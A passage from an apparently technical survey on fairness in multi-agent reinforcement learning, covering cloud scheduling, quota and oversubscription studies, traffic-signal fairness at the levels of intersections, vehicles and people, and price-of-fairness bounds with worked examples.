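Independent agents did worse than cooperative ones at three of the four traffic rates, which supports the researchers' conclusion that selfish balancing is not necessarily best for the whole system. However, the independent agents also used a different learning algorithm, and results varied widely between runs, so the difference may not be due to selfishness. In a larger test with six balancers and 24 servers, the best hand-written rules were about 2% faster than the cooperative agents.

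### How balanced servers can neglect a customer

Suppose an airline and a bakery rent the same platform, which has two identical servers. Each server receives ten one-second jobs, five from each customer, and runs the airline's jobs first. The airline's jobs finish after 3 seconds on average and the bakery's after 8. But both servers always have the same amount of work left, so the reward that Yao and colleagues use stays at its maximum of 1, as it would if the servers alternated between the two customers.

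Customers can also receive equal treatment when servers are badly balanced. If one server runs all twenty jobs, alternating between the two customers, while the other server is idle, the airline's jobs finish after 10 seconds on average and the bakery's after 11. Both customers are worse off than they would be with balanced servers.

An even load protects customers from landing on an overloaded server. If servers handle requests in order of arrival, regardless of who sent them, every request faces roughly the same wait. That is good enough for a public website, where each visitor sends only a few requests. On a cloud platform, a single customer can send thousands of jobs at once, and a customer with one small job then waits behind all of them. This problem could not be seen in the Wikipedia traffic record, because it omits anything that would identify users.

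*SAGA* (2026) describes a scheduler for the requests that AI agents send to clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), and reports load balance and customer fairness separately. Letting idle machines take work from busy ones narrowed the range of utilisation across machines from 23–94% to 68–79%. A separate test used ten customers with varying demand and counted a task as on time if it took at most 1.5 times as long as expected. Under vLLM, a widely used system for running language models, 67.3% of all tasks were on time, but only 43.2% of tasks from customers with light demand were. With SAGA, the figures were 99.2% and 98.7%.

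A good average can hide unfair treatment of some tasks in a system of learning agents. In *Decentralized Task Scheduling in Distributed Systems*, John (2026) gives each of 100 simulated machines its own agent, which observes that machine and has limited information about its neighbours. The agents favour urgent tasks but are also meant to treat low-priority tasks fairly. On a workload modelled on Google's records, tasks took 30.8 seconds on average, against 36.5 under random assignment, and 82.3% met their service targets, against 75.5% for the baselines. These figures don't show whether low-priority tasks were treated fairly, since the 17.7% of tasks that missed their targets could all have been low priority.

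### Customers' shares as a training goal

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Driven Task Scheduling Algorithm for Multi-Tenant Distributed Systems*, put fairness between customers directly into the reward, which is

r = α₁U − α₂D − α₃F

where U is utilisation, D is total delay and F is a "fairness loss" between customers. On records from more than 4,000 Alibaba machines, the scheduler reached a Jain's index of 0.94, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for four earlier schedulers. It also had the shortest delays and the highest utilisation.

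The paper defines neither F nor the quantity that the index compares, which makes these apparently strong results hard to interpret. A Jain's index of 0.94 for customers' shares of the machines would mean something quite different from 0.94 for their waits, which can be equal even when they are long. The scheduler is also a single PPO learner, so the results provide no evidence about cooperation.

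A single learner may be enough when one company owns all the machines. In *CIVIC* (2026), service providers donate spare resources to a common pool and draw on it when they run short. The researchers rejected centralised training with decentralised execution because each provider would need to know the state of the pool and the demands of all the others. They also saw no competition that would require separate agents, since the same organisation controls every provider.

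There is contrary evidence from serverless computing, in which customers submit small functions and the platform finds machines to run them. Qiu, Mao and colleagues developed a multi-agent version of PPO for such platforms in *Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management* (2022). According to *A Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Serverless Computing* (2023), a single agent struggled to converge when several customers shared the platform, and the multi-agent version performed 4.4 times as well. With only one customer, it performed less than 10% worse. These figures measure speed, not how evenly the customers shared the gain.

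An older method combined game theory with reinforcement learning to give users fair shares of several types of resource, even when some users could not connect to some providers. In simulations with data from a Google data centre, it achieved better utilisation and fairness than greedy or random exploration, which are both weak baselines.

*DeepShare* (2026) describes the common practice of dividing a GPU cluster for AI training into fixed quotas, one for each customer. The quotas make allocations predictable and are meant to be fair, but customers cannot easily use one another's idle GPUs. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) lists several more flexible schedulers, including Kueue and Themis. Kueue, a queueing system for Kubernetes, bases its fair sharing on dominant resource fairness, while Themis aims for fair finish times for training jobs.

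*Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) presents a scheduler in which one learning agent ranks the waiting jobs and an optimiser then assigns GPUs, processors and memory. This reverses the design in which a fixed rule decides whose job runs next and an agent chooses the machine. If its agent learns to rank one customer's jobs last, the optimiser can protect that customer only with a constraint designed to do so.

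### Deciding on requests for quota

Microsoft has used cooperative agents to decide how much its own service teams may deploy. A team's quota limits the computing resources it can use. Teams that need more send a request, and the platform approves all of it, part of it or none. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shared Policy for Cloud Quota Management Problem* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2023) splits the task between two policies. One observes the whole platform and sets the ratio of total quota to capacity, which is usually above 1 because teams rarely use their full quotas at the same time. The other acts as each team's agent and decides what fraction of the team's request to approve, using data about that team and a few of its neighbours in the dataset.

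All teams share this second policy, so two teams with identical data get the same answer. Separately trained agents would lack this form of impartiality.

The reward combines the fraction of capacity in use with a fairness term and penalties for two faults, which are quotas that hold back a team's deployment and approvals that exceed the quota available. The fairness term is

R_F = −‖g(c) − g(b)‖ − ‖g(d) − g(b)‖

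where b lists the approved fractions, d the teams' current deployments and c their credit scores, which reflect how well they have used earlier quotas. The function g replaces each number by its rank, and the bars measure the distance between two lists of ranks. A decision is therefore perfectly fair, with a score of 0, when the teams with the largest deployments and best credit scores get the largest fractions of what they asked for.

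This is far from equal treatment. Suppose three teams have deployed 1,000, 100 and 10 processors, and they rank in the same order by credit score. Approving 90%, 50% and 10% of their requests, respectively, gives a score of 0, and so does approving 52%, 51% and 50%. But approving 50%, 51% and 52% gives the worst possible score, even though the platform treats the teams almost alike.

Cheng and colleagues rank teams this way because quota that a team holds but does not use makes planning harder, and the credit score discourages teams from asking for more than they need. The rule disadvantages a small team whose product suddenly becomes popular, because the team ranks low on deployment just when it needs to grow. It may also encourage the kind of cheating that dominant resource fairness prevents, since a team could deploy machines it doesn't need to move up the ranking.

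The policy for total quota receives its own fairness reward plus α₁ times the deployment reward, and the policy for approvals receives its own deployment reward plus α₂ times the fairness reward. Fairness therefore affects the training of the approval policy, which determines the ranks, only through the α₂ term.

The tests used a simulation fitted to data from Microsoft's internal teams. The learned policies in the table were trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The greedy policy was given each team's deployment in advance, so its utilisation is close to the highest possible.

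| Policy | Fraction of capacity deployed | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.43 | −867 |
| Greedy | 0.87 | −986 |
| Single agent | 0.50 | −883 |
| Two policies, α₁ = 1, α₂ = 1 | 0.83 | −374 |
| Two policies, α₁ = 5, α₂ = 1 | 0.10 | −352 |
| Two policies, α₁ = 15, α₂ = 1 | 0.25 | −377 |
| Two policies, α₁ = 1, α₂ = 15 | 0.27 | −361 |
| Two policies, adaptive weights | 0.84 | −363 |

With equal weights, the two policies came close to the greedy policy's utilisation and reduced its unfairness by 62%. Cheng and colleagues found both measures sensitive to the weights and warn that a bad choice can undermine the method. The fairest setting in the table left 90% of capacity unused. Raising α₁ to 5 gives deployment more influence, yet deployment fell from 0.83 to 0.10. At α₁ = 15, both measures were worse than with equal weights. These results look more like failed training than a trade-off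 between efficiency and fairness. The adaptive method, which adjusts the weights during training, did slightly better than equal weights on both measures.

The system has since replaced staff who checked each request on Microsoft's internal platform. Cheng and colleagues report a significant drop in the quota that teams request but don't use. They give no figures for the drop and no fairness results from live operation.

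### Selling more processors than exist

Customers usually request more computing power than they use. In five days of data from an internal cloud, nearly 70% of requested processor capacity went unused. Providers can therefore oversubscribe, which means setting aside fewer processor cores for a customer than the customer requested. The customer may still use the full amount as long as the machine has room. If too many customers on one machine become busy at once, the machine overheats or crashes. (Providers at the time did this only with internal customers.)

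*Learning Cooperative Oversubscription for Cloud by Chance-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives each customer an agent that sets aside 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 100% of the requested cores. The agents observe current requests, the resources each customer already holds and the hour of the day. They share one reward, the total number of cores saved. Cooperation helps because customers are busy at different times. If an email service peaks in the morning and a backup service at night, a machine can hold both with less capacity than the sum of their peaks.

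A chance constraint limits the danger. A machine counts as hot when usage passes a threshold, set at 60% of its capacity. With a probability of at least 95% at the strictest setting, no machine may be hot in more than one fortieth of the time steps. To avoid a separate constraint for each of several hundred machines, Sheng and colleagues treat the whole cluster as hot whenever any machine is. They then require the cluster to be hot, on average, in less than

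(1 − 0.95) × 1/40 = 0.00125

of the time steps, or one in 800. This is sufficient because if the cluster were hot for a fortieth of the time in 5% of episodes, those episodes alone would bring the average up to one in 800. A multiplier of the kind described in the previous section then turns this average into a penalty.

The tests replayed records from an internal cloud with 13 customers and from Microsoft's public cloud, Azure, with nine. At the strictest setting, with the internal cluster initially empty, the agents saved 59.9% of requested cores, compared with 49.9% for a method that predicted each customer's highest usage separately. On Azure, where customers used a much larger share of what they requested, the agents saved 10.4%, compared with 8.2% for the best other method that met the safety limit.

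This reward does not account for fairness between customers. If two customers each request 100 cores, setting aside 60 for each saves 80 cores, and so does setting aside 20 for one and 100 for the other. The agents have no reason to prefer the equal division unless it is safer. The customer with 20 may never notice, because it can use the rest of its 100 cores while the machine has room. It also benefits from the safety limit, which covers every machine in the cluster. But the limit does not determine which customer must use less when a machine fills up, and the one with the smallest reserve is most at risk.

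Several of the same researchers later moved away from reinforcement learning for this task. In *COIN*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe reinforcement learning as difficult to deploy on real systems and instead use imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy examples of good decisions.

### Dividing computing power without learning

When a platform knows how much each customer gains from extra resources, it can calculate the division directly. Baser, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Resource Allocation for Fleet Intelligence*, do this for devices such as drones, which run image-recognition models on board and can borrow computing power from a shared cloud. Their method, Fair-Synergy, treats the accuracy of device i as

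Uᵢ = (ρᵢ⁰ + ρᵢ)^γᵢ

where ρᵢ⁰ is the computing power on board, ρᵢ is the amount from the cloud, and γᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Harder tasks have a higher γ, which means that extra power goes on helping for longer. A standard solver then finds the division with the highest total accuracy.

Baser and colleagues give the example of two drones, one with a single processor and one with two. Suppose the cloud has three more to share. If both drones have equally hard images, the best division gives each drone three processors in total, so the weaker one gets two from the cloud and the stronger one gets one. Baser and colleagues consider this fair because the device with less gets more.

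The outcome changes when the stronger drone has harder images. With γ = 0.3 for the weaker drone and 0.6 for the stronger, even the last bit of cloud power raises the stronger drone's score at a rate of about 0.315 per processor, while the first bit would raise the weaker drone's score at a rate of only 0.3 per processor. The stronger drone therefore gets all three processors and the weaker one gets none.

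Baser and colleagues call their condition for the best division "proportional fairness", but it is the condition for the highest total. Proportional fairness in the usual sense would give the weaker drone one processor and the stronger drone two. The diminishing returns in the accuracy formula often spread resources among the drones, but they do not guarantee any drone a share.

In 1,000 simulated allocations per setting, Fair-Synergy beat the alternatives by up to 25% when devices were applying trained models and 11% when they were training them. Its advantage grew with the number of devices. With 100 devices training models, total accuracy was 51% higher than under dominant resource fairness and 76% higher than under random allocation. Leximin (the refinement of max-min fairness that Chen and Hooker call leximax) did best for the least accurate device. The researchers report no index of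 equality.

Fair-Synergy needs no trial and error, and anyone can check whether its answer is optimal. But it requires knowing every customer's accuracy curve, and it divides the cloud's resources once, without accounting for what customers received before or will need next. Baser and colleagues leave repeated allocation to future work, along with a decentralised version in which devices would bid for resources.

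## Whether intersections, vehicles or travellers should be treated fairly

Fairness in traffic signal control can be measured across intersections, the flows that meet at each intersection, vehicles, or the people who ride in vehicles or cross on foot. Researchers have trained controllers at each of these levels, and a controller that is fair at one level can be unfair at another. Cloud platforms have the same problem with fewer levels, since a platform can spread load evenly across its servers and still serve its customers very unevenly.

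### The case for each unit

Intersections are the easiest users to work with. Each agent needs data only from its own intersection's roads. The list of users is short and never changes, so a welfare function sorts nine utilities instead of thousands. Each intersection is also there every day, so it is reasonable to average its results over many days. But adding up all the traffic at an intersection can hide the neglect of a side road when the main road flows well.

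Treating each flow as a user takes the side road into account again. It also matches how a signal works, since every phase gives green to some flows and red to others, and it allows the guaranteed shares that Raeis and Leon-Garcia propose. However, a flow of one car counts as much as a flow of forty unless someone weights the flows.

The argument for fairness between vehicles, rather than roads, is that drivers are the ones who lose time. In *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define equity as low variance in individual travel times and reward the agent more for releasing a vehicle that has spent longer at the intersection. Both choices are meant to keep a busy road from starving a quiet one of green time.

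In one version, the reward for releasing a vehicle is η^T, where T is its travel time in seconds and η is an "equity factor". This factor cannot be very large, or the agent would gain by making a lone car wait. With a discount factor of γ per second, releasing the car T seconds after it arrives is worth (ηγ)^T when it arrives, which grows with T if η is above 1/γ. Yan and colleagues provide a method for finding a rough upper bound on η.

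Counting vehicles gives busy lanes more influence because they hold more drivers. Wan and colleagues criticise some earlier fair controllers for favouring drivers in busy lanes too much.

The argument for counting people instead of vehicles is that a full bus should have a stronger claim to green time than a car with only a driver in it. *HumanLight* (2024) describes a decentralised controller that maximises the number of people who get through each intersection. Vehicles with more occupants gain priority, which gives commuters a reason to share rides. Counting people also means including pedestrians. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in *VPLight* that pedestrians are hard to model because they move irregularly and do not keep to lanes. The city also has to estimate how many people are in each vehicle.

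### A bus and five cars

Suppose a bus with 40 passengers (ignoring the driver) waits on one approach to a signal, and five cars with one occupant each wait on the other. The signal lets one approach go at once and holds the other for 30 seconds.

| Users | Measure | Bus first | Cars first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intersection | Total vehicle waiting | 150 s | 30 s | Cars first |
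| Two approaches | Average wait | 15 s | 15 s | Tie |
| Six vehicles | Average wait | 25 s | 5 s | Cars first |
| 45 people | Average wait | 3.3 s | 26.7 s | Bus first |

The ranking of the two plans can reverse when people are counted instead of vehicles, and using a fair welfare function does not prevent this. Max-min fairness ranks the plans equally because the longest wait is 30 seconds under both. The generalised Gini function ranks the plan that makes fewer users wait higher, so the cars go first if the users are vehicles and the bus goes first if they are people. The variance of the waits is the same under both plans, whether it is calculated across vehicles or people, so it also ranks them equally.

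### A driver who meets several red lights

Even a measure based on vehicles can miss a badly treated driver if it resets at each signal. Suppose ten cars drive through three signals in a row, and ten different cars cross their path at each one. One plan makes the through cars wait 40 seconds at every signal and lets the crossing cars go without waiting. Another never stops the through cars and makes the crossing cars wait 40 seconds.

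The difference between the two plans appears only in each driver's total wait over the whole trip. The through drivers lose two minutes each under the first plan, whereas nobody loses more than 40 seconds under the second. Comparing intersections does not show this difference, because the average wait at each one is 20 seconds under both plans. Nor does comparing flows, because under both plans one flow at every signal waits 40 seconds and the other does not wait. Even a list of every wait at every signal contains the same 60 numbers under both plans, half of them 40 and half of them zero.

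A driver who crosses three signals does not fit the model behind SOTO, the design that maximises a welfare function with a selfish and a team-oriented network. Zimmer and colleagues assume that each user's utility depends on only one agent, and they leave users who depend on several agents to future work. The driver's wait depends on three agents, one at each signal. Even when the users are intersections, the assumption is only approximate, because a queue at one signal can block the next.

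Splitting a traveller's delay among several signals would matter less if the goal were only to minimise total waiting, because each agent could count the waits at its own signal and the counts would add up to the total. This does not work when the welfare function penalises inequality between travellers. If it squares each traveller's total delay, for example, the result is larger than the sum of the squared waits at each signal. The difference comes from products of waits at different signals, which no agent can calculate from its own data. The agent at the third signal on a route also cannot distinguish a driver who has already lost 80 seconds from one who has just set out, so it cannot determine whose wait the welfare function should weight more heavily.

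A cloud customer with jobs on several hosts is in a similar position, but the platform can add up the customer's results because all the jobs belong to one account. A traffic signal would need cameras or messages from vehicles to do the same for a driver.

### Splitting nine intersections into eighteen roads

Zimmer and colleagues tested a finer unit of fairness in an 18-user version of their grid. Each agent was responsible for two roads, a split they call artificial, and its critics produced two estimates instead of one. SOTO still worked, but the outcome was no fairer than with nine users.

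This is some evidence that an engineer does not need to switch from treating intersections fairly to treating roads fairly, at least on a grid like the one tested. It is much weaker evidence about vehicles or people, because each of the 18 users combined all the drivers on a road, and a driver who stopped at several intersections was counted separately at each.

The split also narrowed the focus of the welfare function. Zimmer and colleagues halve the Gini weight at each rank, so the three worst-off users carry about seven eighths of the total weight, whether there are nine users or 18. The agents therefore concentrated on three roads instead of three intersections. A finer list of users might help, and the narrower focus might make learning harder, but the test can't separate the two effects.

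### Counting people on a street in Melbourne

The most detailed evidence on travellers comes from *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, in which Zhang and colleagues simulate three busy intersections on Elgin Street in Melbourne. Their controller, MA2B-DDQN, is a double DQN whose reward at each step is

r = −(people in delayed vehicles + pedestrians waiting to cross)

A vehicle counts as delayed when its speed is below 5 km/h. The controller observes each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and number of occupants, and the number of pedestrians waiting in each of eight zones per intersection.

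The signals run through four phases in a fixed order, and the controller plans two phases at a time. For each intersection, it chooses one of 49 ways to divide the green time between the two phases. It also chooses their total length, from 30 to 70 seconds, which is the same at all three intersections. A network that scored every combination would need 49³ × 41 outputs, or about 4.8 million. MA2B-DDQN scores the options for each choice separately, so it needs only 3 × 49 + 41 = 188. Zhang and colleagues call this action branching. One network with access to the whole corridor makes all the choices, so the agents are much less independent than SOTO's.

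The tests covered seven traffic scenarios, with 20 runs of each. The table shows average results in seconds for ordinary off-peak traffic. CMRM is a version of PPO in which agents attend to their neighbours, and MAA2C is a multi-agent actor-critic method.

| Controller | Delay per traveller | Delay per vehicle | Wait per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signals timed as a green wave | 111 | 140 | 316 |
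| CMRM | 126 | 156 | 46 |
| MAA2C | 99 | 113 | 90 |
| MA2B-DDQN without action branching | 104 | 130 | 51 |
| MA2B-DDQN | 87 | 98 | 77 |

MA2B-DDQN had the lowest total delay for people in all seven scenarios. Excluding a close variant of the same design, it beat the best alternative by 10% to 20% in six scenarios and by only 2.75% in the other, where traffic was close to the street's capacity. But in each of the six scenarios that included pedestrians, at least one other method gave them shorter waits. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because far more people travelled in vehicles than on foot.

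The stated aim is equity between travellers, but the reward is a plain total. It counts everyone equally but does not penalise inequality. Instead, the fixed order of phases keeps a lone pedestrian from waiting indefinitely. Every phase gets at least 10 seconds of green, and a full cycle takes at most 140 seconds.

The published averages support a limited claim about fairness if drivers and pedestrians count as two groups. In the off-peak scenario, CMRM gave pedestrians short waits but delayed vehicles by an average of 156 seconds, whereas neither group averaged more than 98 seconds under MA2B-DDQN. In all six scenarios with pedestrians, the longer of the two groups' average delays was lower under MA2B-DDQN than under any of the nine alternatives. MA2B-DDQN therefore does well by the standard of max-min fairness, though only between two very large groups. Zhang and colleagues do not report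 how delay varied between individual travellers, or separate bus passengers from people in cars.

Three of the same researchers had already used a reward based on delayed travellers in M2SAC, a corridor controller built on soft actor-critic and presented in *Towards fair lights* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). M2SAC can postpone the last phase of a cycle until the next cycle and divide the green time among the remaining phases. In the researchers' tests, this option improved the results further. It also shows how treating all travellers equally can still hurt a few of them. If only two people are waiting for the last phase, postponing it may well reduce the total delay, but those two have to wait until the next cycle.

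### Equal treatment or priority

In the example of the bus and the cars, counting people puts the bus first without a special rule for buses. Other designs treat vehicles as the users and give some of them priority. Idris and Cabri (2025), in *Sustainable Mobility Through Intelligent Traffic Signals*, train a signal at one intersection with a penalty of 5 for each stopped vehicle and a further 15 for each stopped bus or emergency vehicle. A bus therefore counts as four cars however many people are on board. The five cars would go before a bus with 40 passengers, because the penalty is 25 for stopping the cars and 20 for stopping the bus, while even an empty bus would go before three cars.

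Average waits fell from 8.81 seconds without the priority rule to 6.54 with it. But the controller with priority also received a bonus whenever the intersection was nearly empty, so priority may not account for all the improvement. Idris and Cabri do not report waits for buses and cars separately, so it is unclear how much buses benefited or whether cars waited longer.

A more systematic way to give priority comes from Yu, Siddique and Weng, in *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*. They have in mind services such as data centres, where some customers pay for better service but customers on the same tariff should still get equal treatment. Each user k has an importance pₖ, and the importances add up to 1. After sorting users from worst off to best off, the function gives the user in place i the weight

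ωᵢ = W(Pᵢ) − W(Pᵢ₋₁)

where Pᵢ is the combined importance of the i worst-off users. W is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is made by joining the running totals of the ordinary Gini weights with straight lines.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, three users have utilities of 10, 5 and 15. The first is the priority user, with an importance of 4/6, and the others have 1/6 each. Combined with ordinary Gini weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, these importances give the three utilities weights of 2/3, 1/4 and 1/12, for a total score of 9.17. The score stays the same if the two ordinary users swap utilities, but it drops to 6.25 if the priority user swaps with the user who has 5. The ordinary Gini function gives 8.33 in every case.

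Yu and colleagues explain importance as counting a user several times. At the intersection, giving a bus an importance of 40/45 and cars 1/45 each produces the same result as a Gini function over 45 equal people. Favouring the bus in this way treats its passengers the same as the people in the cars. An ambulance, by contrast, gets priority because of the patient's need, not the number of people inside. A city could also give pedestrians extra weight because they wait in the rain. Zhang and colleagues include a separate weight for pedestrians in their reward, but set it to 1, the same as for people in vehicles.

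### Whether one number hides who loses

To show who loses, which in their view a single welfare number hides, Nguyen and colleagues set a tolerance band around the mean x̄. An agent with result xᵢ has an excess of

eᵢ = max(|xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄, 0)

so differences smaller than the fraction τ of the mean do not count. The full measure, which they call the minimum reallocation of excess, is

H = ½ Σ |eᵢ − ē|

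where ē is the average excess. Training enforces a limit on H, divided by the number of agents, with an adjustable multiplier.

This measure does not do what the argument requires. Swapping two agents' results leaves H unchanged, so it is as symmetric as the measures it is meant to replace. It can also miss severe inequality. With τ = 0.1, suppose four agents receive 0, 0, 2 and 2. All four have an excess of 0.9, so H is zero, its best possible value. If an agent with 2 gives 0.5 to an agent with 0, the results become 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and H rises to 0.5. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that such a transfer can never raise H. Each agent also receives a signal of how far it is outside the band, but that signal has no effect on training once the multiplier has fallen to zero.

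The experiments used two grid games and no traffic. In the job-scheduling game, where equal turns would give each of four agents 25% of the time, adding the constraint to FEN raised the worst-off agent's share from 3% to 5%. Adding it to SOTO lowered the best-off agent's share from 98% to 85%, but the worst-off agent still got nothing. The SOTO baseline was also much less fair than Zimmer and colleagues had reported. With centralised training and the Gini function, its coefficient of variation was 1.71, compared with their 0.12, so some of the improvement may come from correcting a badly trained baseline.

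The worry is still reasonable. If a signal delays one side street every morning, its residents have a complaint that residents of streets that take turns being delayed do not. Defenders of impartiality can reply that, as with the two customers who shared a machine, a symmetric function reflects this difference if it scores each street's average utility over many mornings. The score leaves out only the street's name, as it should, because the same delay would be just as bad for any other street with an equal claim. An engineer can still find out which street is losing from the list of utilities used to calculate the score.

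This reply assumes that users can be tracked over time. A system can track a street or a cloud customer, but a traffic signal does not normally identify a commuter who returns each day. A controller that treats vehicles impartially could therefore keep the same person waiting every morning, because it counts them as a new user each time.

### One controller, four scores

These studies don't settle which unit a city should use, because each scores its controller mainly at the level its designers chose. Zimmer and colleagues compare waits between intersections or roads, while Zhang and colleagues compare averages for vehicles and people. A direct test would train one controller for fairness between intersections and score the same simulated trips by intersection, flow, vehicle and person. The vehicle and person scores would have to cover whole trips, so that a driver who stops at three signals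 counts as one user with one combined delay.

Training the same algorithm with each of the other units would show how much worse travellers fare when a controller uses the cheaper data. If a controller trained with intersections as the unit served travellers nearly as well as one trained with travellers as the unit, a city could rely on its existing detectors. If the rankings reversed, as they do for the bus and the five cars, the city would have a reason to pay for counts of passengers and pedestrians. The Elgin Street simulation already has most of what this test needs, including vehicle occupancy, pedestrians and three signals in a row.

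## Whether fairness reduces efficiency

Fairness can reduce efficiency compared with the best possible controller and still improve it compared with selfish agents. A signal that stops a busy road to let one car cross will usually let fewer cars through in total, and fairness can never raise the total above the best achievable. But selfish agents often fall well short of that best total, so fair agents can outperform them. Several studies of learning agents report that fair agents moved more traffic or collected more resources than selfish ones.

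### The most that fairness can cost

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) consider a central decision maker who divides resources among n users. If S is the highest total utility that any division can produce, and F is the total under the fair division, then

price of fairness = (S − F) / S

A price of 0.2 means that the fair division produces 20% less than the most efficient one.

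The decision maker knows every user's utilities and has full control of the allocation. Each user could reach the same maximum utility if the others' interests did not matter. The set of achievable utilities is closed, bounded and convex, so any weighted average of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Under these conditions, Bertsimas and his co-authors prove that the price is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

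1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

With nine users, √n is 3, so the limits are 1 − 5/9, or about 44%, and 1 − 36/100, or 64%.

| Users | Highest price of proportional fairness | Highest price of max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Some simple networks reach these limits. One example has five links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Each link carries one local connection, and four long connections cross all five links. Total throughput is highest, at 5, when the local connections get all the capacity. Max-min fairness gives each of the nine connections 1/5, for a total of 1.8, which is 64% less. The total falls because long connections use capacity on every link.

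The percentages are upper limits, and the actual loss can be far smaller. If several customers can make equally good use of a processor, any division that uses all of its time gives the same total, so dividing the time equally does not reduce the total. The 8.6% limit for two users under proportional fairness is also slightly too high. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers it to 6.7% but leaves the limit for nine users unchanged. For three users, the corrected limit is one sixth, which equals the loss in the two-link network described earlier, where proportional fairness reduced the total from 2 to 1.67.

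*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) extends the analysis to the whole alpha-fair family. In the worst case with n users, total utility falls to a fraction of its maximum proportional to n^(−α/(α + 1)), and the worst-off user's utility falls to a fraction of its max-min level proportional to n^(−1/α). Ignoring constant factors, raising α from 1 to 2 with 100 users lowers the first fraction from 1/10 to about 1/22 and raises the second from 1/100 to 1/10.

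These are also worst cases, and in a particular network a higher α can increase throughput. *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* presents a network in which fairer allocations are always more efficient, so it carries more traffic under max-min fairness than under proportional fairness. An allocation chosen purely for throughput would still carry at least as much as either.

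The most efficient allocation may also be politically unavailable. Bertsimas and colleagues note that researchers have proposed many ways to reschedule American flights at the lowest total cost of delay, but most remain unused, ostensibly because they ignore fairness between airlines. If the airlines would block the efficient schedule, comparing a fair schedule with it is a poor way to measure how much efficiency is really lost to fairness.

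### When the limits do not apply

The limits can fail when the set of achievable outcomes is not convex. When the two customers in the earlier example split each day on their shared machine, it finished eight jobs instead of ten, a 20% loss of efficiency that is well above the 11.1% limit for two users. Averaging over days makes the set convex, and alternating days keeps the total at ten, with no loss.

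Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, show why the same is true of a central controller that may choose actions at random. Each user's expected return is a weighted sum of how often the controller takes each action in each state. Linear constraints determine which frequencies are possible, so these frequencies form a convex set, and so do the resulting returns.

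Agents that act separately may not have this option. Suppose two agents share a machine, cannot exchange messages, and both fail if they try to use it at the same time. If one always tries and the other never does, the machine is always busy. If both try at random half the time, each succeeds a quarter of the time, so equal treatment halves the machine's productive time. With a shared clock, the agents could avoid this loss by alternating steps.

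Fairness can also reduce efficiency more when users differ in how much they can gain. If two jobs compete for a machine, and one earns 3 per turn and the other 1, always serving the first earns 3 per turn. Proportional fairness gives them equal time and earns an average of 2, a loss of one third. Making their earnings equal gives the less valuable job three quarters of the time and earns an average of only 1.5. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that the upper limit on this loss is highest when one user can gain a great deal and all the others very little. A main road and several almost empty side streets may come close to this.

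When traffic-signal rewards are negative waiting times, the percentage loss from fairness depends on the constant added to make them positive. Suppose a fair controller raises total waiting at nine intersections from 90 to 100 minutes. If each intersection's utility is 20 minutes minus its wait, total utility falls from 90 to 80, a loss of 11%. If it is 100 minutes minus the wait, the total falls from 810 to 800, a loss of 1.2%. The limit of 64% for nine users therefore can't be applied directly to waiting times, and reporting the extra minutes is clearer.

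### How fair agents can raise throughput

The price of fairness compares the most efficient allocation with the best fair one, assuming a decision maker who can find and enforce both. Independent learners may not find either. For example, a signal that keeps its cross street moving can let the queue on the main road grow until it blocks the previous intersection. If a fairness objective includes the blocked drivers, more traffic can get through in total. Economists study losses from selfish behaviour separately, as the price of anarchy.

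Suppose two signals that learn selfishly let 24 cars through per minute. Agents that cooperate to maximise the total let 30 through, because they keep the road between them clear. Agents trained on a fair welfare function also keep that road clear, but they let only 28 through because they stop the main road for a few side-road cars. A study that compared only the selfish and fair agents would report that fairness raised throughput by 17%, although cooperation added six cars a minute and fairness then reduced the total by two.

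To separate the effect of fairness from that of cooperation, researchers need a third group of agents that cooperate to maximise the plain total. These agents should have the same networks, messages, training time and tuning as the fair ones, and differ only in the objective. This means setting α to 0 in alpha-fairness, or making all the weights equal in the generalised Gini function. Comparing this group with the selfish agents measures the gain from cooperation, and comparing it with the fair agents measures the effect of fairness.

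To test whether fairness raises efficiency, the comparison agents, trained to maximize the group's total reward, must also have learned well. In Jiang and Lu's job-scheduling game, agents trained on the group's average reward struggled to improve that shared score and used the resource less than selfish agents did, so outperforming them would not show that fairness raises efficiency.

Zimmer and colleagues included a better control in their simple games, COMA, which uses a central critic to train agents on a shared reward. Without any fairness objective, COMA achieved a higher total than selfish agents. They also trained a version of COMA on the Gini function. Their test at nine intersections, where selfish agents did worse than a fixed cycle, had no matching control, so it cannot separate the effect of the fairness objective from the effect of a shared reward.

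A study of wireless networks, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025), comes close to the ideal comparison by training the agents that control access points on three different rewards. A team reward meant to encourage fairness still led the agents to maximise throughput, because every agent earned something even when the weakest access point failed to transmit. Adding an individual reward protected the weakest access point but reduced total throughput. The agents were already cooperating, so there were no losses from selfish behaviour for fairness to remove.

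A fair rule can also prevent efficient grouping. *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (2025) finds that letting vehicles cross in order of arrival improves fairness but reduces efficiency because it breaks up platoons. If cars arrive alternately from two roads, this rule makes the intersection change direction for every car.

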